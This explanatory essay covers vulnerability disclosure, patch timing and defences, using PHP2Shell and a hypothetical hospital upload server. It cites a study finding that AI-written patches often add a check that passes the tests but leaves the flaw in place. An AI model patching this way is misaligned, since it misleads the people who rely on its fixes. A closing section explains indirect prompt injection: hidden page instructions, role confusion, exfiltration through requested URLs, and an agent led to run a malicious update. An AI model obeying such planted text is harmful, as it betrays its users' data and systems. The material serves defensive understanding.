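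The announcement probably did help attackers before it helped the owners of those firewalls. The devices ran PHP 8.0.30, and PHP versions before 8.2 no longer get official fixes, so the owners had to depend on the firewall's maker. The attacker also needed an exploit built for this product and, to take full control, a second flaw in Linux. The 24 break-ins are therefore poor evidence that the same attacker could have taken over thousands of ordinary websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged on 30 October that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

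#### Did the attackers use AI?

Dream's attacker probably used AI. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, along with an attack tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. (That account gives 25 servers rather than 24.) The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that a model had helped to write them. But none of this shows what the installed programs did, or whether a model worked out the exploit or only tidied the scripts around it. The notes from the PaperCut campaign were much more informative.

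Unit 42 had also seen signs of an AI agent in the attack on the European agency. One sign was that the intruder's commands put labelled headings between blocks of output, which a model can easily read, but human programmers label their output too. Even if an agent was involved, the case is no longer evidence about PHP2Shell.

The evidence that defenders have used AI is much clearer than the evidence that attackers have. SiliconANGLE's Riley credits an AI model in the August audit with showing that attackers could exploit the old bugs in practice. Chainguard's discovery, if it happened as Lorenc describes, suggests that attackers could have done the same.

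#### The November patches

On 19 November, PHP patched another seven critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Users who had hurried to update in October were therefore not fully protected. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes a related flaw that became public on 23 October, two days after the original patches. PHP's fix was still on the way on 19 November, so attackers could have studied the flaw for almost four weeks before users had an official patch.

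### Would different rules help?

Shortening the embargo would give attackers less time to find a flaw for themselves. Restricting it to fewer organisations would leave fewer people who could leak it. A simple formula shows how the two compare. If an attacker has a chance p of finding the flaw on any one day, and each organisation has a chance q of leaking it, then over t days with n organisations informed

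chance that the secret gets out = 1 − (1 − p)^t × (1 − q)^n

PHP's embargo lasted 71 days from Calif's report, and nearly 100 vendors eventually knew. Suppose p and q are both 0.5%, which is a guess.

| Days of embargo | Organisations informed | Chance that the secret gets out |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 100 | 58% |
| 30 | 100 | 48% |
| 71 | 20 | 37% |
| 30 | 20 | 22% |

With these numbers, telling fewer organisations helps more than shortening the embargo. That reverses if better models raise p to 2% a day, because telling only 20 organisations then lowers the chance from 86% to 78%, while cutting the embargo to 30 days lowers it to 67%. Two independent reports on the same day in August, from teams with strong models, suggest that p is rising, so the case for short embargoes should get stronger.

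The argument against a 30-day limit is that PHP could hardly have worked much faster. The main fix touched 390 files, in parts of the language that nearly every request uses, and was still incomplete after 71 days. PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that someone on the team reads each report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict. Since July the team had also worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. With a 30-day limit, it would probably have had to release a worse patch or none at all.

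Programmers could use AI to write patches faster, but those patches may not fully fix the flaws. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious flaws under various conditions. Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Stronger models have come out since, and a skilled reviewer could catch some of these mistakes, but the reviewer's time would then limit how quickly flaws could be patched.

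Hosting companies and the makers of Linux systems need time to prepare their own fixed versions. If fewer organisations are told of a flaw in advance, those left out learn of it only when everyone else does, and their customers are exposed while they catch up. The few companies told early also gain an advantage over their competitors.

Chainguard's early release shows how hard it is to hold even the list's members to a plan. Lorenc says he acted because the flaw was easy to find, much was already public and other vendors had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replies that those vendors had seen only probes and attempts. Barnes agrees with Adermann, arguing that somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first probe is not an embargo. Barnes is right in general, but in this case the CVE numbers had been public for more than 16 hours and several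 attackers were already sending exploit code, so they probably learned little from the early release. Chainguard's users gained about six hours, while other distributors were still packaging their fixes.

Vendors could also describe their patches in less detail, but vague notices would often hurt users more than attackers. An attacker who has both versions of the code can work out much of what the vendor left out, and newer models are better at this. A hospital technician mostly can't, and needs the description to judge whether the update is worth an emergency restart. The 2024 experiment with GPT-4 seems to favour vaguer notices, because the agent did far worse without a description, but that agent didn't have the patch to study.

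Developing the fix in private and publishing it only with the finished release might be more effective. A reader's summary on Schneier's blog lists private development among Madhavapeddy's proposals, along with continuous releases. Private development would have closed the gap in the cohttp case, but he had made the fix public so that more people would check it. With fewer reviewers, more patches may turn out like PHP's in October.

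An old objection to secrecy is that users can't protect themselves from a flaw they haven't heard of. Someone who knew about PHP2Shell in September could have taken an unimportant server offline or changed a setting. PHP's official advisory included a temporary workaround, a change to the memory limit, but Daubois found it in none of the write-ups he read during the leak. The advice people repeated most often applied to only one of the two flaws. So users spent a day alarmed and with poor instructions, which is an argument for publishing the official workaround as soon as an embargo starts to fail.

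Publishing it in September would have been riskier. An attacker can learn which part of the code to search from a warning to change PHP's memory limit, and Chainguard apparently needed less information than that. Most site owners would probably not have acted on the warning, and they would have been worse off than under the embargo. The objection to secrecy is much stronger once attackers already know about the flaw, because secrecy then protects users, at most, from attackers who don't yet know about it.

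Automatic updates would avoid some of these trade-offs by giving most users the fix almost as soon as attackers can study it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's main demand as faster patching and releases, and he points to Google's Chrome browser, which sends small updates directly to users. Amazon likewise wants organisations to measure patch times in hours rather than the customary 7 or 30 days. But a faulty automatic update breaks everything at once, and PHP's developers had hesitated since 2024 partly because they feared breaking other people's software. Many projects can't force updates anyway. Madhavapeddy notes that OCaml doesn't control the computers on which people run its software. PHP doesn't either, and its new versions reach many users only through hosting companies, Linux distributors and firewall makers.

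## What can defenders do when patching takes weeks?

Organisations often take months to install a fix, even for flaws that attackers are already using. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's found a median patching time of 87 days for exploited flaws and 107 days for flaws with no known exploitation. Verizon's annual *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they fully patched only 26% of the flaws from CISA's KEV catalog that scanners found on their systems, down from 38% the year before. They patched another 58% on only some machines and left 16% unpatched. The median time to a full fix was 43 days.

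AI can't have caused much of this delay. Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The Moody's figures use data from February 2026. Patching may have become faster or slower since then.

### Why the medians range from 9 days to 87

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the median in those records was only 9 days.

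Part of the difference arises because Moody's appears to count from public disclosure, while Verizon and Qualys count from the day a scanner detects the flaw on the organisation's own network. Suppose the hospital scanned its servers on 1 May and found Ferry's flaw. It installed the patch on 19 May, 35 days after the vendor released it and 33 days after public disclosure, but only 18 days after detection.

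Qualys also counts each copy of a flaw separately, while Verizon's 43 days end only when a company has patched every copy. If a company has the flaw on ten machines, and each has a 65% chance of being patched within four weeks, the chance that all ten are patched by then is 0.65^10, or about 1.3%. Companies often patch similar machines together, so the real difference is smaller.

Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* warns that average patching times leave out flaws that haven't been fully fixed. Verizon's 43-day figure seems to have this problem, because companies completed only about a quarter of the fixes. The typical exploited flaw probably stays open somewhere in a company for much longer than 43 days.

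A count of open flaws, by contrast, makes patching look slower than it is. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that between 86% and 97% of the open serious flaws at 1,293 firms were at least 90 days old. A firm can fix most flaws quickly and still have mostly old ones open. Suppose it gets 100 new flaws a month, fixes 90 of them after ten days and leaves the other 10 open for two years. On any given day it has about 270 open flaws, and 210 of them (78%) are more than 90 days old.

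The reported slowdown in patching, from 32 days to 43, may partly reflect a difference in what was measured. In ASIS International's account of Verizon's 2025 report, 32 days is the median for edge devices, the firewalls and similar equipment between an organisation's network and the internet. If the earlier figure in the 2026 report came from there, the comparison is between edge devices and all exploited flaws. The fall in the share of flaws fully patched is better evidence that patching got worse.

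### How many systems are open when the attack comes?

If half of the remaining unpatched systems get the patch every m days, the share still open on day t is

share open = 0.5^(t/m)

| Half patched every | Open on day 1 | Open on day 5 | Open on day 30 | Open on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 days | 99% | 96% | 79% | 49% |
| 43 days | 98% | 92% | 62% | 23% |
| 7 days | 91% | 61% | 5% | under 1% |
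| 1 day | 50% | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |

Patching modestly faster does little against a fast attacker. Halving m from 43 days to 21.5 lowers the share still unpatched on day 5 only from 92% to 85%. It helps far more against an attack on day 60, when the share falls from 38% to 14%. But according to Rapid7 figures cited by Pogorelec, 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure. To be mostly patched within a week, organisations would need an m of a few days.

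The formula is only roughly right. In the Qualys records, 35% of the copies were still open on day 28, which corresponds to an m of about 18.5 days. With that value, 77% should have been open on day 7 and 3% on day 90. Instead, 60% to 70% were open on day 7, and the share still open levelled off at 9%. Organisations patch the easy machines faster than the formula predicts and hardly patch some others at all.

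### Why patching is slow

The hospital needed 35 days partly because its technicians tested Ferry's update and waited for a quiet night to restart the server. A larger organisation may also need approval from several managers. Many organisations don't know everything they own. deSouza describes security teams that still track their machines in spreadsheets and overlook some, occasionally including the servers that control everyone's accounts. Nobody schedules updates for a machine if it isn't clear who is responsible for it.

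Defenders can't patch some equipment. The maker of a hospital scanner may have to approve any change to its software, and a factory controller may run for years without a planned stop. The firewalls that an attacker broke into after PHP2Shell contained a version of PHP that no longer got official fixes.

The amount of work has grown too. Verizon's median organisation had 16 different exploited flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, and each may affect thousands of machines. The Qualys records contain 527 million copies of exploited flaws for 2025 and 296 million for 2024. Judging by the shares still open after 28 days, organisations closed about 343 million copies within that time in 2025, which was 59% more than the 216 million in 2024 but a smaller share of the total. Some of the growth may reflect wider scanning, since Verizon says only that the number of organisations stayed about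 the same, not whether each scanned as widely as before.

Organisations fix 30% to 40% of the copies in the first week, a share that barely changed over four years. Verizon suggests this may be something like a physical limit, but as Abbasi says, it applies only where people review, approve and schedule each patch. Although Qualys has a commercial interest in this distinction because it sells software that automates those steps, the distinction is sound.

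### Which flaws should come first?

An organisation that can't patch everything in time can still choose which flaws to patch first. The KEV catalog is the simplest guide, because it lists flaws that attackers have already tried to use. The US government's old directive gave federal agencies 14 days to fix most listed flaws and six months for the older ones. On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced it with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which bases deadlines on four yes-or-no questions about each flaw. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for every combination of answers.

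| What the flaw allows | Not in KEV, internal system | Not in KEV, public system | In KEV, internal system | In KEV, public system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial control, hard to automate | Next upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Total control, hard to automate | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Partial control, easy to automate | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
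| Total control, easy to automate | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |

"Check" means that the agency must also look for signs that somebody has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Ferry's flaw gives total control of a public server and attacks on it are easy to automate, so an agency would have three days even before the first known attack. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) states that every listed flaw giving total control gets three days and a check, but the table has an exception for internal systems where the attack is hard to automate.

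The three-day deadline is feasible only because few flaws qualify for it. According to Tenable, CISA found at one large agency that 1% of the open copies fell into the three-day group, while more than 60% could wait for the next major upgrade. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) objects that the deadlines are shorter than those of most mature companies and run through weekends, so agencies must fix a flaw by Monday if CISA lists it on a Friday. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that CISA's guidance also says agencies should work out within two hours of a listing whether it puts them in the most urgent group.

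The full deadlines start in early December 2026, after agencies have had 180 days to prepare, so there are no results yet. The directive doesn't bind companies or hospitals, though CISA recommends its approach to everyone. The UK has a simpler rule in Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversees. Organisations that want the certificate must install fixes for critical and high-risk flaws within 14 days.

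The catalog can be late, because CISA needs evidence of an attack before it lists a flaw. It can also miss flaws that attackers are trying to use, and it included none of the OpenEMR flaws that they tried within a day. Better-organised companies fix flaws before CISA lists them. In the Qualys records, organisations closed 63.7 million copies of flaws before they were listed, 30% more than in 2024, although the share closed that early fell from 17% to 12%.

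The list also doesn't show when attackers have lost interest in a flaw. Verizon examined 1,526 listed flaws and found records of attacks on 991 of them in the previous 12 months. About half of those 991 were under attack almost every day, and four-fifths of that group had CVE numbers from before 2024. Once attacks on a flaw stop, the chance of new ones within 30 days falls by about half after one month, by half again at three months and by half once more at about nine. After a year without attacks, past exploitation has little bearing on that chance. Verizon therefore suggests that an unlisted flaw under attack this week may deserve attention before a listed one that has been quiet for months.

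Exploit-prediction scores such as EPSS try to identify dangerous flaws before the first attack. Such a score needs to be combined with what the machine is worth:

expected loss = chance of a successful attack × damage

Multiplied by the possible loss, a 70% chance on a test machine worth $1,000 gives $700, while a 5% chance on a server whose loss would cost $5 million gives $250,000. Someone who sorts by the score alone would patch the test machine first. EPSS also doesn't estimate whether an attack on a particular machine would succeed, so the organisation has to judge that itself.

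All these methods use the past to predict what attackers will do. Verizon acknowledges that generative AI could undermine its own model, which assumes that attackers can develop and maintain only a limited number of exploits at once. If AI makes it profitable to attack products like Ferry that used to be too obscure, scores based on past attacks will be too low for those products.

### Updates that install themselves

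Automatic updates remove most of the waiting. The program downloads the new version from the vendor's server, verifies that it came from the vendor and installs it, often at the next restart. Careful vendors send each update to a small share of machines first and stop the rollout if those machines start to crash.

The evidence that automation helps is indirect. Tenable gives a half-life for flaws, the m in the formula, of 36 days on Windows and 369 days on network appliances such as firewalls. After 30 days, 56% of the Windows flaws would still be open, compared with 95% of the appliance flaws. After a year, almost none of the Windows flaws would still be open, compared with half of the appliance flaws. Windows machines commonly get updates automatically or from a central tool, while updating a firewall can interrupt everyone's connection. Automation surely accounts for some of the tenfold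 difference, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

A faulty update can do more damage than an attack. In July 2024 one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Suppose one in 200 updates stops the hospital's file server for a day, at a cost of $20,000. The expected cost is $100 per update. If waiting five weeks carries a 1% chance of a break-in that would cost $500,000, the delay costs $5,000, so the hospital should let Ferry update itself. With a machine that keeps patients alive, a bad update could be so harmful that the answer reverses. (These numbers are invented, but a hospital could estimate its own.)

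deSouza recommends automatic patching for public systems where possible. He also mentions a conflict that affects programmers, who build their software from other people's libraries. If they take every new version at once, they get fixes quickly, but they may also install a version that an attacker has tampered with. Waiting a few days gives others time to notice, and gives attackers the same few days to exploit the old version.

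### Taking systems off the internet

The hospital could put Ferry behind a virtual private network (VPN), so people would have to log in to the network before opening the upload page. A criminal scanning the internet then couldn't reach the server to attack it. This also works against zero-days, because the hospital doesn't need to know about the flaw.

The directive rewards agencies for moving a server off the public internet. Before Ferry's flaw is in the KEV catalog, doing so extends the deadline from 3 days to 60. Tenable describes this extension as a general rule, but once CISA lists a flaw like Ferry's, the deadline is 3 days whether or not the server is public. The shorter deadline seems right, because an intruder already inside the network can still reach the server. Agencies also have to label their public systems and confirm the list every quarter, which should at least uncover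 forgotten ones.

Some systems have to stay public, such as an online shop or a page where patients send documents. The VPN gateway is also a public system with flaws. ASIS International reports that edge devices and VPNs made up 22% of the targets of vulnerability exploitation in Verizon's 2025 report, up from 3% a year earlier. The half-life for network appliances is 369 days, so putting Ferry behind a neglected gateway may only give the attacker a different flaw to use.

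### Blocking rules

A blocking rule is a filter in front of a program that rejects requests resembling a known attack. For Ferry, it could refuse any upload whose file name contains characters that don't belong in a file name. A company such as Cloudflare can add a rule for all its customers within hours, without restarting anyone's server. One of Cloudflare's filters stopped the PaperCut attack completely in at least one case.

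deSouza suggests agreeing on emergency measures in advance, so that staff can restrict access to a server during an attack without waiting for a meeting. For the hospital this could mean closing the upload page for two days while the technicians test the patch. Outside laboratories would have to send files some other way, and he recommends a second system, built on different technology, for the most important work.

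Filter rules fail when an attacker finds a form of the attack that they don't match. If a rule stops 95% of the variations that an agent produces, and each attempt is independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will get through. Twenty strange requests from one address are easy to notice, so a rule works much better with an alarm. A stricter rule would catch more variations but would also reject some genuine uploads. Rules leave the faulty code in place, so they can help protect it until it is patched but shouldn't replace the patch.

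### When the attacker gets in anyway

The hospital can also limit what an intruder could do from Ferry's server. Network segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only the needed connections between them. Ferry's server might accept files and pass them to one storage machine, with no route to the patient records. The server also shouldn't hold an administrator's password that works on other machines. Verizon found that attackers misused passwords or other credentials at some stage of 39% of breaches, though only 13% began that way.

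Such barriers can slow an attacker like the PaperCut operator, who once took full control of a network five minutes after gaining a foothold.

Barriers help most when they fail independently. If an intruder has a 30% chance of passing each of three independent barriers, the chance of passing all three is 2.7%. That chance rises to nearly 30% if one stolen administrator password opens all of them. Barriers also tend to weaken over the years as organisations add exceptions, such as to let someone run a report or to get a printer working, and often forget to remove them.

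Network devices are a good place to start, since a firewall rarely has a reason to contact an unknown computer. deSouza advises blocking unnecessary outgoing connections from these devices and investigating every attempt. This can reveal an intruder even if nobody knows which flaw they used.

Detection on ordinary computers is harder because harmless events far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a system examines a million events a day, of which ten belong to an attack. If it detects 99% of the harmful events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones, it produces about ten real alarms and 1,000 false ones. A person who takes ten minutes to check each alarm would need about 168 hours to get through one day's alarms. AI agents could do much of that checking, and Google sells agents for it, but deSouza gives no figures for how often they are right.

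Speed is the other difficulty. When an attacker can take full control in five minutes, even an analyst who answers every alarm within half an hour is too late to prevent it. Software can disconnect a machine in seconds, but a false alarm may then shut down the hospital's laboratory system. Automatic disconnection is easier to justify for one office laptop than for a server that a hundred people depend on.

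### Can AI help repair software faster?

Defenders who have the source code can search it for flaws before release. Mozilla has done this with Firefox. deSouza mentions two of Google's own tools, Big Sleep, which looks for flaws, and CodeMender, which also repairs them. A flaw that the programmer fixes before release never needs an embargo, a CVE number or a patch. Ferry's mistake in 2019 was common, and today's models would have a good chance of catching it.

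Repairing released software is harder because of everything that already depends on it. An AI-written patch can pass the tests and still leave part of the flaw open, as Mierczuk's team found with earlier models. A separate agent can catch some of these mistakes by trying to break the patched version, since it can clearly tell when an attack has worked, just as an attacker can.

AI could also shorten the hospital's own testing. An agent could copy the server, install the update on the copy, repeat last week's uploads and report anything that behaves differently. This might cut the work from several days to a few hours. It would miss problems that last week's uploads didn't trigger, though, and somebody would still have to arrange the restart.

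#### Proofs instead of tests

A test shows that a program behaved correctly on the inputs somebody tried, while a formal proof covers all the inputs within its stated limits. The author writes the required property in precise mathematical language and proves it step by step, and a small checking program confirms every step. The author can be a person or a language model, because the checker rejects a bad proof from either.

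Such proofs used to take too much work for ordinary software. The one for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. For example, the proofs for a library for RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Claude had to fix bugs it found in some of the libraries before it could complete their proofs.

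That example leaves out larger inputs, programs that do several things at once and mistakes that aren't memory errors. Ferry could have been proved memory-safe and still run a stranger's commands, because its server was correctly executing faulty code. Someone would have had to specify a different property to prove, that no part of a file name can become a command. A proof about a library also doesn't cover the password on the server where the library runs.

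Even so, the project is probably the best evidence that AI can give defenders an advantage attackers can't match, because even a better model can't find a memory error where a correct proof rules one out. But 123 libraries are a tiny part of the software in use, and anyone who hasn't installed the new versions is still exposed to the bugs that Claude fixed along the way.

### Will defenders come out ahead?

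deSouza expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, as vendors use it to clear the flaws out of their code, but only after a "critical window of risk".

Restrictions on the best models should give defenders a head start. Poireault cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that freely downloadable models are four to seven months behind the leading ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months. Suppose a vendor uses a leading model to find a flaw on the day the model is released, takes the customary 90 days to issue a fix, and half of the users have installed it 87 days later. Almost six months have then passed, and half of the systems are still vulnerable. By that time, an attacker may well be able to download a model that can find the flaw without help. An attacker who studies the patch can use a much weaker model and start when the patch is released, about three months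 earlier.

The clean-up therefore increases the risk for slow patchers. If 5% of fixed flaws are worth exploiting, a vendor that fixes ten a year has a 40% chance of revealing at least one worth exploiting. A vendor that uses AI to fix 100 has a 99% chance. Putting all 100 fixes into a few large updates means less work for the hospital, but each update it postpones then leaves more flaws unpatched. Someone whose software updates itself overnight gets nearly all the benefit of the extra fixes with little of the added risk.

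The supply of flaws may not run out, either. Programmers keep adding features, and AI lets them write far more code. If they check the new code as thoroughly as the old, flaws should still become rarer, but a company that uses AI only to write code faster may end up with more flaws.

Volunteers write much of the software that companies depend on, and they can't hire more people when flaw reports increase. Moody's Ratings (2026) warned in March that poor AI-generated reports were wasting the time of people who fix software. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* links this overload to the closure of two programmes that paid people for finding flaws, one run by the file-transfer project cURL and the other by the company HackerOne. In April 2026 the US standards institute NIST narrowed its work on the national vulnerability database, whose details many organisations use to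 identify which flaws affect their systems.

Projects can automatically reject some bad reports by requiring a working demonstration that an AI system can run. That doesn't help with valid reports, and about three-quarters of the reports rclone has been getting contained something to fix. Companies that use AI to find flaws in free software could send a tested patch with every report, or pay someone to review it. Otherwise, an unpaid maintainer does the work that makes those companies' products more secure.

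Moody's Ratings (2026) found in April that industries that left more exploited flaws open for over 45 days later had more security incidents, although the same industries may also have been careless in other ways. Telecommunications and education were among the slowest to patch, and nearly half of the PaperCut victims were schools and universities. Safer code will help organisations like these, or the accountants who took a year and a half to update Ferry, only if someone installs it or the software updates itself.

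## How can a public web page attack a chatbot?

In indirect prompt injection, a model acts on instructions that a stranger put in something it reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the attack and gave the first full account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. They also showed it working on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, soon after the chatbot launched.

### From a forum post to an answer

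In the earlier example, a hospital technician asks a chatbot which version of Ferry is safe to run. The stranger's forum post might be mostly ordinary advice but contain a hidden instruction for AI models to recommend the version from before the April patch.

The chatbot's search returns a ranked list of pages, and its software fetches only the first few. If the forum page isn't among them, the attack fails. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that an injection can affect a model only after its page reaches the context.

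A program called an extractor then reduces each fetched page to plain text. A web page contains text and rules for displaying it. A browser applies the rules, so a person can't see white text on a white background or text one pixel high. Extractors commonly ignore the rules and keep this hidden text.

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) tested this with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden. The software that extracted the page's text dropped two, which were in a code comment and an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text. A human visitor saw that a subscription cost £52, while the model also received an instruction to tell the user that it was free. Which instructions get through depends on the software. Bing Chat, for example, did read the instructions that Greshake's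 team had put in code comments.

Finally, the software adds the extracted text to the model's context. If the model treats the forum passage as something a stranger wrote, it can ignore the passage or warn the technician. If it treats the passage as an instruction, the chatbot gives the technician bad advice in its usual confident tone.

### Why the model has no firm boundary

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it estimates

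P(next token | all the tokens in the context so far)

The company's instructions, the technician's question and the forum post all come after the vertical bar. The formula has no separate place for text that the model may read but must not obey.

Companies put special markers around each part of the model's input to show whether it came from the company, the user or a tool such as web search, and they train the model not to follow instructions in tool results. An outsider normally can't produce these markers. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the model has only learned a tendency to respect them.

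Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how strong that tendency is in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained simple classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activity, which kind of marker surrounded a piece of text. The training examples used the same neutral web text inside every kind of marker, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers.

They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. With the correct markers, that text scored 85% as reasoning. It scored 83% with no markers, and still 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words. Similarly, when text sounded like a user but was marked as a tool result, several models still represented it mainly as the user's.

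So the models seem to identify the speaker largely by the style of the text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model confused the roles least to 70% where it confused them most. That is only a correlation, but a second experiment suggests that style is a cause. When the researchers reworded one type of attack to keep its argument but remove its imitated style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

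A model does not obey every command it reads. Plain commands on a web page succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on all but one of the models tested. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may keep the roles apart better.

#### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs use a language called SQL to give commands to databases. Suppose Ferry has a search box for finding files by sender, and the server builds its SQL command by joining the typed name to some fixed text. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor could change the command by typing a piece of SQL instead of a name, and might be able to read every customer's files. Ferry's file-name flaw is closely related to this attack.

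Programmers can prevent it with a parameterised query, in which the server sends the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the name separately. The database never treats the contents of the slot as part of the command, so whatever the visitor types, the database only looks for a sender with that name.

David C's main argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's NCSC published in December 2025, is that a language model has no separate slot for data. Databases handle instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. Inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", and training or labels can only imitate that boundary. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

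In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. David C agrees about the weakness but calls the comparison dangerous, because a developer who knows about SQL injection may expect prompt injection to be fixed just as completely.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has permissions and can be tricked into using them for somebody who lacks them. The forum poster can't read the hospital's documents, but the technician's chatbot may be able to, and the poster can try to direct the chatbot.

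The argument is about current models, and somebody may yet design one that handles commands and data separately. Even that might not be enough, because people often want a model to follow instructions that it finds on a page. For example, the technician might ask an agent to install Ferry's update by following the steps on the vendor's website. Willison raises a similar case, in which a software package's documentation includes an instruction for coding agents to run a malicious helper program before testing, which looks like normal preparation. Unlike a database storing a sender's name, an agent constantly has to judge whether the text it reads is good advice.

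### Jailbreaks, injections and plain falsehoods

People use "prompt injection" for several different things. The main differences are who wrote the text and whom it is meant to work against.

| | Who writes the text | How it reaches the model | What the writer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The user types it | An answer that the model's maker forbids |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The user types it | To override the instructions of the business running the chatbot |
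| Indirect prompt injection | Somebody else | The model reads it in a page, email or document | To make the model act for the writer |
| False information | Somebody else | The model reads it in a page, email or document | To have the model repeat a falsehood |

The first two rows overlap. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot after customers found that it would swear on command, which could fit either row. The incident embarrassed DPD, but the customers reading the answers had given the commands themselves. In an indirect injection, the person using the chatbot didn't write the commands and usually can't see them. Willison complains that developers who confuse injection with jailbreaking often dismiss injection as a problem for the model's maker.

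A web page can mislead a chatbot with false information alone, without giving it any instructions. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website declaring himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write, and within a day ChatGPT and two of Google's AI services were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Germain writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that a child could do the same. Probably no other source contradicted his claim, so a false claim about a well-known subject should be harder to spread.

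A perfect boundary between instructions and data would not have stopped Germain, because his article contained no instructions. Whoever wrote the forum post could likewise leave out the hidden passage and falsely claim that Ferry's April update deletes files. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain notes that an ordinary search engine sends people to the page itself, where they can see that a man is praising himself. A chatbot may repeat the claim without showing that he made it about himself.

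### The same post with three different chatbots

An injection does more harm the more the AI system can do, as Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* noted in March 2026.

#### A chatbot that only answers

If the chatbot can only search the web and write answers, the poster can do no more than mislead its users. The poster uses the hidden passage to tell the model to recommend the old version of Ferry. A technician who believes the answer will leave the hospital open to a flaw that criminals have been using since 28 April.

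Greshake's team got Bing Chat to give false summaries of search results. In another test, one of the researchers played a journalist asking about the weather. The chatbot steered the conversation to his work, obtained his name and then urged him to follow a link with the name encoded in it. Clicking the link would have sent his name to whoever ran the linked site. The hidden instructions gave the chatbot this goal but did not tell it how to persuade him. An attacker can therefore use a chatbot to obtain private data it doesn't already have, if the chatbot can persuade the user to supply the data and click the link. The researchers kept their test page on their own computer and did not publish any injections.

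Some AI systems that only give answers still make decisions that people rely on. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported hidden text on a scam page selling "military glasses". The text was meant to make AI systems that review advertisements approve the advert. Unit 42 knows of no case where this has worked on a real reviewer. Its article begins with a note telling AI agents not to follow the examples, but the note can work only on a model that takes instructions from web pages.

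#### A chatbot with secrets and a way to send them

If the chatbot can also read the hospital's list of servers and open web addresses, the hidden passage can direct the model to look up the hospital's version of Ferry. The passage then directs it to open an address on the poster's website that has the version number in it. The website's log records every address that visitors request, so the poster learns that the hospital hasn't installed the patch and could then use an ordinary exploit for Ferry against it.

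Willison lists three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible, which he calls the "lethal trifecta":

- The system has access to private data, here the list of servers.
- It reads untrusted content, here the forum post.
- It can communicate with the outside world, here by opening an address.

Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Without the list there is nothing to steal, and without the web request the list never reaches the poster. The third condition is the easiest to overlook because many harmless features satisfy it. When a program loads an image from another website, it sends that site an address, which can contain stolen data. A link that the user clicks can send data the same way.

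#### An agent that can act

The technician might instead ask an agent with a command line to install the right version. The hidden passage then directs the agent to a supposedly corrected update on the poster's website. If the agent downloads and runs it, the poster's program runs on the hospital's server with the technician's permissions.

Willison's three conditions concern data theft, but an agent can do harm without meeting all of them. It could delete files or shut down the server even if it had no access to secrets and no way to send data out.

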